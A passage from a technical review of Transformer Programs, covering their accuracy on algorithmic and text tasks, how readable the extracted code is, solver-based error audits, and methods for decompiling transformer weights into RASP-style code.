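| head 2 output | bos | bos | bos | bos | bos | 2 | bos | 1 |

The letter at position 7 is "a". Head 1 wrote "a" at position 2, so head 2 copies the 1 from there. The letter at position 3, "b", is new, so head 2 defaults to the BOS token and the classifier outputs "unknown". This combination of heads is an induction head, which researchers had already found in ordinary transformers. The best of five trained models had perfect accuracy on new sequences.

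The code also contains a rule that looks like a mistake, in which position 9 copies from position 0 instead of position 8. Position 9 is the last one, so no later position reads what head 1 writes there. The rule therefore has no effect, and nothing in training would have corrected it.

The program is also more specific than its description, because it implements "the position before" as a list of separate cases rather than as a subtraction. The list has no rule for position 10, so the program can't process longer inputs.

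### Results on algorithmic tasks

Friedman and colleagues then trained models on the seven kinds of task that Weiss and colleagues used for RASP. Inputs had at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. For each task, they tried several model sizes with five random starts each, picked the model that did best on validation data and measured its per-token accuracy on 2,000 other inputs. They also repeated the experiment with models that had no counting heads or numerical MLPs. The table gives the number of heads per layer and the length of each program before and after pruning.

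| Task | Accuracy | Accuracy without numbers | Layers, heads | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.75% | 3, 8 | 1,893 → 713 |
| Histogram | 100% | 83.20% | 1, 4 | 324 → 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 55.89% | 3, 4 | 1,309 → 423 |
| Sort | 99.83% | 99.99% | 3, 8 | 1,503 → 635 |
| Most frequent | 75.69% | 64.13% | 3, 8 | 1,880 → 666 |
| One bracket type | 99.30% | 99.43% | 3, 8 | 9,975 → 892 |
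| Two bracket types | 99.09% | 99.17% | 3, 4 | 5,406 → 733 |

Five of the seven programs scored above 99%. Removing numbers lowered scores only on the three counting tasks. The bracket programs did just as well without them. Since the natural way to check brackets is to keep a count, these programs must have used some other method for these short inputs.

The tasks are very small. Inputs have at most eight tokens, including special tokens. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) counts only 19,530 possible inputs for its version of the sorting task, which uses lists of up to six numbers from 0 to 4. Friedman and colleagues trained on 16,000 inputs. If their lists came from a similar range, the model saw most of the possible lists during training, so a high test score is weak evidence that it learned to sort. A model with high per-token accuracy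 can also get many complete answers wrong.

The convertible models became less accurate when Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length from 8 to 16, and less accurate again when they also doubled the vocabulary. Standard transformers declined much less, and the gap between the two exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The training method worked less well as the number of options grew. The drop wasn't a failure of length generalisation, because the models had trained on the longer inputs.

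### Results on text

Named entity recognition means labelling the words in a sentence that belong to the name of a person, place, organisation or other entity. Friedman and colleagues trained their model on about 14,000 sentences from news articles. The model learned to represent each word by four categorical variables with 32 possible values each. The baseline gives each word the label it most often had in the training data.

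| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

Precision is the share of reported entities that are correct, recall is the share of true entities that the model found, and F1 combines the two. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) repeated the comparison and found a similar gap, with an F1 of 75.8 for the Transformer Program and 66.6 for the standard model. Both standard transformers were small and had no pretraining beyond their word vectors, so these results don't show that Transformer Programs can compete with modern language models.

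The program uses context in ways a person can follow. For example, one head copies a variable from the previous word. If the variable has the value shared by "at", "In" and similar words, the classifier raises the score for a location. This helps separate places from organisations, which are easy to confuse.

On four text classification datasets, the program's accuracy ranged from 3 points below the standard transformer's to 0.7 points above it. On two of them, judging film reviews and separating opinions from facts, a simple model that ignores word order did about as well as either, so these datasets barely test whether the program can combine information from different words.

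### Are the programs readable?

Friedman and colleagues studied one sorting program closely. It comes from a smaller model than the one in the results table, with two layers and four heads per layer. It is over 99% accurate and has about 300 lines, not counting the classifier's weights. A RASP program for sorting distinct numbers needs four. One of the first-layer heads uses this rule:

```python
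def predicate_0_0(position, token):
    if position in {0}:          return token == "3"
    if position in {1, 2}:       return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}: return token == "4"
    if position in {7}:          return token == "0"
```

At positions 1 and 2, the head checks whether the list contains a 1, and if it does, the classifier raises the score for answering 1. At positions 3 to 6, it does the same with 4. This heuristic is sensible because small numbers belong near the beginning of a sorted list and large ones near the end. But if the list is [0, 0, 0, 1], the correct answer at positions 1 and 2 is 0, so other parts of the program have to outweigh this head. The program consists of many such partial heuristics, and no part of it contains the rule for sorting.

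Some parts are easier to read. In the program for two bracket types, one head copies the previous token, and an MLP outputs 13 if an opening bracket comes directly before a closing bracket of the wrong type, as in "(}". A second-layer head then searches for a 13, because one such pair makes the whole string invalid. The number 13 is arbitrary, so a reader has to look up its meaning in the MLP's table.

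In response to doubts about readability, Friedman and colleagues say that readers can trace how information moves through the program and inspect it with ordinary debugging tools. They suggest reading a complicated program as a collection of feature functions, each understandable by itself, rather than as a single algorithm. They also concede that the programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and recommend research on automatic analysis and on training methods that favour simpler programs.

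This reply is more convincing for named entities than for sorting. People expect a labelling program to combine many clues, so a list of clues is a reasonable explanation. But sorting has a short, exact method, and a reader wants to know whether the program follows it. Because the classifier adds up contributions from all the variables, a reader can't predict the program's output from one function. Lee and colleagues inspected two programs that rank tokens by frequency, each with 96 learned heads and MLPs and more than 2,000 lines. They could explain individual mistakes but did not recover the full algorithm of either program.

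### Is the training or the architecture at fault?

Friedman and colleagues think training is a bigger problem than the limits of the architecture. They tested this on reversing a sequence, with a vocabulary and maximum length of 16. A correct program fits into two layers with one head each. It works like the RASP program, except that head 1 finds the length by copying the position of the end-of-sequence token. The MLP then subtracts the current position from the length, and head 2 copies the token at that position.

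They set some of the model's choices to match this program, left the rest random and then trained the whole model. They never set the MLP's internal weights or the classifier's weights. The table gives the per-token accuracy of three runs.

| Choices left random at the start | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| all | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| none of those that could be set | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| which variables the MLP reads | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
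| head 1's predicate | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| which variables head 1 reads | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| head 2's predicate | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| which variables head 2 reads | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

The model can therefore represent a nearly perfect solution, but training rarely finds it from a random start. The MLP was easy to train, but attention was much harder. Friedman and colleagues write that the model fails if even one part of either head starts out random, but one run in the fourth row reached 99.1%, and the other two did about as well as the worst run with everything set. A single wrong choice may be hard to correct because the other parts only help once it is right. For example, if head 2 reads the wrong variable, the MLP's subtraction has no effect on the answer.

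Lee and colleagues add evidence from late in training, when the choices sharpen. They trained five models on the double histogram, using more data with a wider range of counts. While the choices were still mixtures, every model at some point gave completely correct answers for more than 99.89% of inputs. The final programs did so for 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100% of inputs, so four of the five models lost accuracy as the temperature fell.

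The architecture is not free of blame, however. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand for several tasks, with these sizes:

| Task | Size of the hand-written program |
|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 layer |
| Reverse | 2 layers |
| Sort | 3 layers, with one counting head per layer for each possible value |
| Brackets, one or two types | 6 layers |
| Addition of n-digit numbers | n + 2 layers |
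| Most frequent | 2 layers and a very large lookup table |

The bracket program is deeper than any model that Friedman and colleagues trained, though smaller programs may exist. Lee and colleagues trained six-layer models on both bracket tasks, and these did not solve them either, which again suggests that the problem is training. For the most-frequent task, the table grows roughly as N^V for inputs of length N and V different values. With N = 8 and V = 6, it has about 260,000 entries, whereas the MLPs of Friedman and colleagues read only two variables. Their models' low score on this task could come from the architecture, the training or both.

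### Changes to training and attention

Lai-Dang and colleagues tried to improve both, with three changes.

The first concerns how the choices sharpen. Softmax always gives every option some weight, while a function called sparsemax can give weak options exactly zero. For scores of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.51, 0.35 and 0.14, and sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. As the temperature falls from τ₁ to τ₂, training moves gradually from one to the other:

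$$y = (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\,y_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2}$$

(An appendix has α at 1 above τ₁ and 0 below τ₂, which is the wrong way round.)

The second change lets a head mix its predicate with continuous attention scores. A small network sets the proportions based on how far the head's attention is from a reference pattern. The third change adds position information to the values that counting heads read, so these values no longer have to be whole numbers.

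| Task | Friedman and colleagues | Same method, rerun by Lai-Dang and colleagues | With the three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 66.78% | 91.81% |
| Most frequent | 75.69% | 76.44% | 80.80% |
| Two bracket types | 99.09% | 97.98% | 98.14% |
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.74% | 99.99% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 99.98% | 99.86% |

The largest gain, on the double histogram, depends on a baseline that scored far below the original result. Lai-Dang and colleagues list 10,000 training examples for this task instead of 16,000, which may explain part of the difference. On the most-frequent task, the mixed attention alone raised accuracy to 77.34%, while the new sharpening method alone lowered it to 73.61%. Accuracy was highest with all three changes combined.

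They also report shorter programs, for example 827 lines instead of 5,520 for classifying questions. They count active rules and operations as lines, so these figures aren't comparable with the line counts of Friedman and colleagues. It is also less clear that the code describes the whole model, because the printed examples contain only if-then rules, without the continuous scores or the network that mixes them in. Non-integer values cause a similar problem, because Friedman and colleagues relied on bounded integers to list every input of an MLP.

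Lee and colleagues built their own version of the three changes but did not reproduce the gains. On the most-frequent task, average per-token accuracy over five runs was 65.0%, compared with 81.8% for the original method. Differences between the implementations may have contributed to this result.

Lee and colleagues also tested position coupling, an arithmetic method that Cho and colleagues introduced in 2024 for ordinary transformers. It gives related tokens, such as digits with the same place value, the same position number. They used an addition task from *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a student reproduction by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues. Average accuracy was 90.9% with position coupling and 91.6% without it.

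### Formulas instead of lookup tables

Programs become long partly because they describe arithmetic case by case. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) use formulas instead. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single real number. Each head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP combines two numbers into a new one. As in a Transformer Program, the choice of inputs sharpens as a temperature falls.

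The conversion tests whether each attention head attends to the position a fixed distance back, or to the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. For each MLP, it records inputs and outputs and uses symbolic regression to search automatically for a formula that fits them. It then works backwards from the output, dropping variables with very small weights and replacing the others with their definitions.

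One task is to output 1 if the current bit x differs from the previous bit p, and 0 otherwise. The extracted program is

$$v = 3.57\,(p - 0.41)(x - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$\text{output} = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,x + 0.17\,p$$

Multiplying this out gives about 0.99x + 0.99p − 2.00xp + 0.01. Up to rounding, this is x + p − 2xp, an exact formula for the task. The formula is not obvious from the raw code, but a standard algebra tool can find it.

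The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. The exceptions were two simple tasks at 98% and 99%, a task on division by 3 at 67%, and a physics simulation of magnetism at 2%. An earlier method for recurrent networks solved 21 of the same 24 tasks, but it can't handle tasks with continuous values. The Discrete Transformer's programs had small errors on five further tasks of that kind. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, so the success rate applies only to tasks that suit the method.

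They could also steer which algorithm the model learned. To find the larger of two neighbouring numbers, the model normally used an MLP. When they removed all MLPs, a head learned to pick the larger number directly. In a simulation of a spring, the model normally calculated each value from the two before it. When they hid those two values, it learned an equivalent formula that uses an older one:

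$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t \quad\longrightarrow\quad y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

In this task, the model can evidently read earlier correct answers. If it can also do so in the parity task, its perfect score there is less surprising, because each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the current bit.

The code is much shorter than a Transformer Program's, but the conversion is no longer exact. A fitted formula describes an MLP only for inputs like those in the data. A head may also fit neither attention pattern, although Zhang and colleagues found that such heads didn't affect the results in their tests. Unlike a Transformer Program, the architecture has no counting heads, and because each head copies a single number, combining information from many positions may take more layers as the input gets longer.

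## Checking a learned program for errors

Even if an extracted program is too long to understand as a whole, researchers can run it on chosen inputs, translate it into logic or test it on every short input. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues, who work at the company Martian, published an audit of this kind. They trained Transformer Programs on nine tasks, with 48 model sizes per task and five random starts per size, which makes 2,160 models. Their procedure has five steps:

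1. Count an answer as correct only if every token in it is correct.
2. Compare the soft model, whose choices are still mixtures, with the code extracted from it.
3. Ask a logic solver for an input on which the program breaks the task's rules.
4. Run the code on that input to confirm the error.
5. If there are few enough possible inputs, run the program on all of them.

### Scoring whole answers

Token accuracy is the share of output tokens that are correct, and sequence accuracy is the share of inputs for which the whole output is correct. The table gives both for the best model on each task. Friedman and colleagues call the frequency ranking task "most frequent".

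| Task | Token accuracy | Sequence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| One bracket type | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Two bracket types | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Token accuracy doesn't reliably show which program gets more whole answers right. The double histogram program gets more tokens wrong than the program for two bracket types, but it gets fewer whole answers wrong because its errors are concentrated in fewer inputs.

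Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. The output has as many positions as the input, and filler tokens take up the positions after the answer. For 47 + 52, the scored output is two digits and three filler tokens, so a model that got only the filler right would still score 60%.

### The earlier reproduction

Oosterlaar and colleagues reported only token accuracy in their 2024 study. They first trained models with the settings that Friedman and colleagues had found best, then searched the same 48 model sizes that Lee and colleagues later used.

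| Task | Original result | Same settings | Wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79% | 99.89% | 99.99% |
| Histogram | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Double histogram | 98.40% | 99.67% | 99.99% |
| Sort | 99.83% | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent | 75.69% | 82.39% | 83.14% |
| One bracket type | 99.30% | 99.65% | 99.94% |
| Two bracket types | 99.09% | 99.22% | 99.64% |

Oosterlaar and colleagues reproduced the original results. Six of the seven improved even with the same settings, and they could not explain why. A single layer was enough to sort with 100% accuracy on the test set. They also tried to read the extracted programs but could not draw conclusions because the flow of information was too hard to follow.

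Their results for addition are less reliable. Lee and colleagues found that the code that generated the problems wrongly stored each answer as one token instead of separate digits and wrongly limited the second number to one digit. In the reproduction, larger models did better without index hints (labels that mark the place of each digit). After Lee and colleagues corrected the code, the best model with hints did much better than the best one without.

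### What extraction can lose

Extraction keeps only the strongest option from each component's mixture, which can greatly reduce accuracy. After 71 of 500 epochs, one soft model trained on addition answered 90.50% of problems correctly, while the program extracted from the same weights answered 14.16%. The soft model was scored more strictly, because it also had to get the filler right, so the scoring doesn't explain the difference.

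If this run followed the usual schedule, the temperature was still about 1.3 at that point. Three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would then have weights of 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. Extraction would keep only the first option and discard the other 41% of the mixture, which later components had learned to use.

Training to the end gives the components time to adapt to sharper choices. The final program from the same run scored 56.12%, well above the early program but still 34 percentage points below the soft peak. A researcher who saved the checkpoint with the best soft score would therefore have extracted a much worse program.

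Logic gate networks, which learn what kind of gate (such as AND or OR) to put at each node, have the same problem. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates three sources of error. Let E_soft be the error of the trained soft model and E_code the error of its discrete version, with a star for the lowest error that any model of that kind could reach. Then

$$E_{\text{code}} - E^*_{\text{code}} = (E_{\text{soft}} - E^*_{\text{soft}}) + (E^*_{\text{soft}} - E^*_{\text{code}}) + (E_{\text{code}} - E_{\text{soft}})$$

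The first bracket measures imperfect training. The second is never positive, because soft models include discrete ones as a special case. The third measures the effect of the conversion. If a perfect addition program exists for the model above, these terms are 9.50, 0 and 76.34 percentage points, so most of the error comes from the conversion. Even a conversion that loses no accuracy may not give the best discrete network, because choosing the strongest option for each component separately may not give the best combination.

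Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) reduced the conversion loss in logic gate networks by 98%. They added Gumbel noise and used a straight-through estimator, which makes discrete choices when computing the output but uses the soft mixture to compute gradients. Training for Transformer Programs already uses this noise, so the estimator may be worth trying there.

The temperature schedule also matters. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature too quickly severely damaged a different program-learning system. When Lee and colleagues raised and lowered the temperature in three cycles, average token accuracy on frequency ranking fell from 81.8% to 55.4%. But they had not separated the effects of the schedule and the training data.

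### Searching for errors with a solver

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that there are none. Lee and colleagues used an existing framework that translates a program's weights and the task's rules into conditions for the solver Z3. For the histogram, the question is whether any list of a given length makes the program output a wrong count. There are three possible results:

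- **The solver finds an input.** The researchers run the Python code on it. If the code's answer is correct, the translation was wrong for that input, so they exclude it and search again, up to 20 times.
- **The solver proves that there is no such input.** The program is then correct for that length, provided the translation is accurate.
- **The solver runs out of time.** The check has then shown nothing.

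The task's rules also have to be complete. For frequency ranking, the framework checks that the answer contains each value once and that the counts never increase, but it doesn't check the order of tied values. Any violation it finds is a real error, but a program could pass and still get ties wrong.

The solver is slow on long inputs. It took about 100 minutes to check a double histogram program on all lists of six values, and it did not finish checking lists of seven within eight hours. Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 lists of seven and found no errors.

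Running every input is less practical for the bracket tasks, because 15 brackets of two types can form about a billion strings. The solver found errors in a program for each bracket task, but it timed out on a six-layer program for the task with two bracket types.

### A program that counts to seven and answers six

One histogram program scored 100% on its test set, but the solver found an error. Given seven copies of 4, the program should output 7 at every position, but it outputs 6. In condensed form, the relevant code is:

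```python
matches = select(tokens, tokens, same_token)
count   = aggregate_sum(matches, ones)   # 7 at every position
classes = [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]             # answers seen in training
answer  = classes[argmax(scores)]        # 6
```

The count is correct, but the classifier has no label for 7 because it takes its labels from the training data, and no training example had 7 as an answer. Such examples are rare, since only one in 46,656 lists of seven values from six symbols repeats a single value throughout.

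Lee and colleagues counted such errors in another model of the same size by running it on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values. It failed on 42. A test set of 2,000 lists drawn uniformly at random from these would miss all 42 errors about 78% of the time, so a perfect test score is weak evidence that a program has no rare errors.

The missing label explains only the errors on the six lists with seven equal values. In the other 36 lists, the most common value appeared six times, and the classifier already had a label for 6. Lee and colleagues therefore added many examples with high counts to the training data and retrained the whole model. All five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 inputs.

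The retrained program still counts the same way, but its classifier has different weights. One head counts seven 4s, and another adds up this count over the seven matching positions to give 49. The table shows how these numbers affect the scores for 6 and 7.

| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| count, 7 | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| sum of counts, 49 | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
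| total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count itself favours the wrong answer, and the program gets the right one only because the sum of counts outweighs it.

The same remedy mostly failed for sorting. Five ordinary models made 4 to 20 errors each on the 19,530 possible lists. One error was sorting six 3s into [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3]. Adding lists with many equal values fixed the errors on lists of six identical values but raised the average number of errors from 11 to 48. Lee and colleagues think the repeated difficult examples crowded out other inputs.

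After about 30 retraining runs with different mixtures, one sorting model made no errors. The test covered every input, so that model is correct on the whole domain, and picking the best of 30 doesn't weaken the result as it normally would. The training method is still unreliable, since the other four models trained on the same mixture made 1, 2, 4 and 68 errors.

### A correct count that leads to a wrong answer

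One program, meant to rank the numbers in a list from most to least common, returned [4, 4, 1] for [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] instead of [4, 3, 1]. Lee and colleagues traced the incorrect second entry to a head that had correctly counted four 4s. The classifier multiplies this count by a separate weight for each possible answer and adds each result to that answer's score.

Retraining with more ties produced another program, which returned [4, 1, 1] for the same input. This time the program counted the two 3s correctly, but the count favoured the wrong answer.

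| Contribution at the second position | First program: 3 | First program: 4 | Retrained program: 3 | Retrained program: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the count | −8.584 | −1.445 | −8.129 | 2.142 |
| everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 | 17.165 | 11.629 |
| total | 7.310 | 14.353 | 9.036 | 13.771 |

Without the count's direct contribution, the correct answer, 3, would have scored higher than the chosen answer in both programs. But in the first program it would have led by only 0.097, so many other contributions could also have changed the result. The count may also affect later components, so subtracting its direct contribution doesn't show what the program would do without that head.

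Lee and colleagues had added ties to the new training data because many of the errors in an earlier analysis involved them. About 40% of the lists in the new data were meant to have at least three values tied for most common. But the list above has no ties, since its values occur four, two and one times. The retrained program also came close to repeating the original mistake on this list, since its score for 4 was only 0.005 lower than its score for 1.

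More examples don't change how the classifier combines the counts. The value 3 belongs in second place only if exactly one other value ranks above it. As the number of 3s rises, 3 moves into second place and then into first, but a fixed weight on the count can only move 3's score for second place in one direction. The program therefore needs other components to compare the counts before the classifier adds up their contributions.

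Lee and colleagues' hand-written program makes this comparison in a very large lookup table. The table takes every value's count and first position together as input, so it also breaks ties.

Sequence accuracy on frequency ranking rose from 16.45% to 57.60%, but the retrained model was larger and had more training data, its test set contained more ties, and the 57.60% figure is for the soft model. The improvement may therefore have little to do with the ties.

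### Addition after retraining

For addition, Lee and colleagues changed how often numbers of different lengths appeared in training. With a larger dataset and further changes to the model, sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 76.30%. The program still gives 31 for 19 + 22, leaving out the carry.

There are at most 12,100 problems with numbers of one or two digits, even counting leading zeros. Lee and colleagues requested 50,000 examples and allowed repeats, so the model had probably seen most of the problems it still got wrong.

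Their hand-written addition program suggests that depth was not the obstacle. It first labels each column according to whether it produces a carry, blocks one or passes one on. In 58 + 47, the units column produces a carry because 8 + 7 is 15. The tens column passes it on because 5 + 4 is 9, so the answer is 105. The program uses four layers for two-digit numbers, as many as the learned program has. The comparison isn't exact, because the hand-written program pads all numbers to the same length.

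With hints, sequence accuracy rose to 84.22%, but the program gives 107 for 9 + 99. The hints label each number's digits with letters starting from the left, so the units digits of 9 and 99 get different letters. This means the hints don't help the model line up numbers of different lengths, which may have contributed to the error.

### How far the checks reach

| Task | Final sequence accuracy | Result of the checks |
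|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | no errors on lists of 1 to 7 values |
| Sort | 100% | no errors on lists of 1 to 6 values |
| Double histogram | 100% | no errors on lists of 1 to 7 values |
| Reverse | 99.79% | [3, 1, 3] becomes [3, 3, 3] |
| One bracket type | 98.60% | error on 15 brackets |
| Two bracket types | 96.50% | error on 15 brackets |
| Frequency ranking | 57.60% | errors on lists of 2 or more values |
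| Addition | 76.30% | 19 + 22 becomes 31 |
| Addition with hints | 84.22% | 9 + 99 becomes 107 |

Each check that found no errors applies to one set of weights and the stated lengths. The double histogram check did not cover lists of eight values, although the training range included them. For the histogram and sorting, Lee and colleagues checked the discrete neural models. Friedman and colleagues designed the conversion so that the Python code computes the same function, but a bug in the conversion software could still introduce errors. A full check would therefore also run the code.

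Oosterlaar and colleagues tested models on lists up to ten tokens longer than those in training. Training on a wider range of lengths usually helped, and the histogram models did about as well on longer lists as on lists of familiar lengths. This is probably because counting equal tokens doesn't require positions. Oosterlaar and colleagues suggest that one-hot position vectors make it possible, but training never adjusts the rules for positions that don't occur in the training lists.

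Checking a program on inputs of every length requires that its rules don't list positions one by one. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) check programs in C-RASP, the counting language used to predict length generalisation. They translate each program into Lustre, an embedded-systems language in which every variable is a stream of values, so a C-RASP count becomes a running total. The model checker Kind2 then tries either to prove that two programs agree on every string or to find a string on which they differ.

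Counterexamples can also guide a search for simpler programs. The search starts from a correct but possibly complicated program and proposes simpler ones. Every string on which a proposal fails becomes a new example. For balanced brackets, a search using only random examples found a program with 99.5% accuracy on test strings. With counterexamples from Kind2, the search took 21 rounds to find a program that was provably correct for strings of all lengths. This method succeeded within five minutes on 15 of 18 languages.

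No such tool can settle every case, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent. The method also needs a correct program to compare with. Jiang and colleagues search for programs directly from examples rather than extracting them from a transformer, so their proofs don't show what a trained network computes.

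## Recovering a program from a transformer's weights

Researchers who want to find out what a trained network computes have to start from its weights, and they have tried two approaches. One is to train a second network that reads weights and writes code. This has so far worked only on weights that Tracr produced. The other is to rewrite an ordinarily trained transformer as a very long program and then shorten that program.

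### Networks that translate Tracr weights into code

Tracr can generate as many matched pairs of code and weights as a translator needs for training. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 such pairs. Their program generator starts with a pool containing only `tokens` and `indices`. It repeatedly picks a RASP function at random, takes the function's inputs from the pool and adds the result to it. Later it starts removing each variable it uses from the pool, until only the program's output remains. The finished programs have 5 to 12 lines. Thurnherr and Riesen discarded any program that Tracr compiled incorrectly or took minutes to compile.

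The translator is an encoder-decoder transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system. Its encoder receives each weight matrix as one long vector, with labels for the matrix's shape, place and role. Its decoder writes four tokens per line of code, one for the function and three for the inputs. The table shows the results on 1,000 new programs.

| Share of outputs that | Given the correct code so far | Writing alone |
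|---|---|---|
| are identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| compile | 60% | 91% |
| give the same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

When the translator writes a program alone, it produces slightly fewer exact copies but many more working programs. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that this is because it can stay consistent with its own earlier lines. For example, two independent variables can appear in either order, and a continuation that fits one order may not fit the other.

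The 73% measures only behaviour, and two programs with the same outputs can use different steps. Some differences are harmless, as when the translator wrote `x if x > 0 else 0` where the original had `abs(x)`, which gives the same result because x was a count and never negative. But in a sample of 10,000 generated programs, about 60% had the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program, while only about 5% had identical code. A translator can therefore often get the function right with the wrong mechanism. The share of correctly recovered mechanisms is between 26% and 73%.

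Baker (2023) had already worked on the same translation problem in a Cambridge master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr*. Langosco, Baker and colleagues (2024) call networks that read the weights of other networks "meta-models". According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, they applied meta-models to Tracr weights and also used them to detect trojans (hidden behaviours activated by a particular trigger) in image models. Detecting a trojan requires only a yes-or-no answer, so it may be a more realistic goal than reconstructing all the code. Thurnherr and Riesen also propose trojan detection as a next step.

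### Why success on Tracr weights may not transfer

A translator trained on Tracr's sparse, axis-aligned weights would probably fail even on the same models if their residual stream were rotated. The hidden units of trained networks are also in no particular order. As *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* points out, swapping two neurons along with their weights doesn't change a network's behaviour, so a huge number of weight settings compute the same function. A translator for trained networks would have to recognise them all.

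Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training on compressed Tracr models, whose weights look more natural. But compression can change a model's algorithm, as seems to have happened with Lindner and colleagues' sorting model. The translator would then be trained to output the original program, which no longer matches what the model computes.

Size is another obstacle. The best translator has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it translates, and that ratio would rule out using the method on a large language model.

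A translator of this kind also outputs code for any weights it receives, so it can't indicate when a network contains no short program. A user can run the code and compare its outputs with the network's, but this check can't detect a program that produces the same outputs by different steps.

### Rewriting a trained transformer in D-RASP

Huang and colleagues work with ordinarily trained models in the style of GPT-2 and need no examples of correct translations. Their language, D-RASP (decompiled RASP), has two starting variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold a one-hot vector for the token and for the position. It has four main operations:

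| Operation | Result | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | a score for each pair of positions | part of a head's attention scores |
| `aggregate` | a weighted average over the current and earlier positions | a head's average |
| `element_wise_op` | any function of the variables at one position | feed-forward layer |
| `project` | a score for each possible output token | unembedding |

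A selector in D-RASP gives positions real-valued scores, rather than marking them as a RASP selector does. `aggregate` can add several selectors before it applies the softmax. Without a selector, it weights all visible positions equally.

The translation first requires a change to the model. Huang and colleagues replace the variable divisor in layer normalisation with a learned constant:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

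The right-hand side merges into the neighbouring weights. Huang and colleagues prove that if this replacement leaves the model's outputs unchanged, some D-RASP program computes exactly the same function, and its parts come directly from the model's weights. Real models satisfy this condition only approximately, if at all, so researchers have to test it on each model.

The heads of the first layer show how the translation works. Let t_i and p_i be the one-hot vectors for the token and the position at place i, written as columns, and let E and P be the tables of token embeddings and position vectors. The residual stream at place i is then Et_i + Pp_i. A head with query matrix Q and key matrix K gives place j the score

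$$s_{ij} = (Et_i + Pp_i)^{\top} Q^{\top} K\, (Et_j + Pp_j)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each term is a selector:

$$s_{ij} = t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE)\,t_j + t_i^{\top}(E^{\top}Q^{\top}KP)\,p_j + p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}Q^{\top}KE)\,t_j + p_i^{\top}(P^{\top}Q^{\top}KP)\,p_j$$

| Query | Key | Matrix | A rule it could express |
|---|---|---|---|
| token | token | EᵀQᵀKE | attend to copies of the same letter |
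| token | position | EᵀQᵀKP | from an "a", attend to early positions |
| position | token | PᵀQᵀKE | from late positions, attend to the BOS token |
| position | position | PᵀQᵀKP | attend to the previous position |

The rows and columns of these matrices stand for tokens or positions, regardless of the residual stream's dimension. For an alphabet of 26 letters, the first matrix is a 26-by-26 table (plus rows and columns for special tokens) that a person can read. Rotating the residual stream would change E, Q and K but not their product, so the table would stay the same.

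The head then averages `token` and `pos` separately using its attention weights. The average of `token` gives the share of attention that goes to each letter. For example, a head that attends equally to the three letters of "aab" gets ⅔ for "a" and ⅓ for "b". Multiplying the two averages by fixed matrices and adding the results gives the head's original output.

### How the program grows

Later layers work the same way but have more variables to combine. In a model with four layers of four heads, each head adds an averaged copy of every existing variable, so four heads turn 2 variables into 10. If a separate function in the feed-forward layer then processes each of these, there are 20 variables. Every layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a selector for every pair of variables.

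| Layer | Variables it receives | Selectors in its four heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 |

The program has 16,201,616 lines with all other operations included. After pruning, the program for a model of this size that finds the most frequent letter in a string has three lines.

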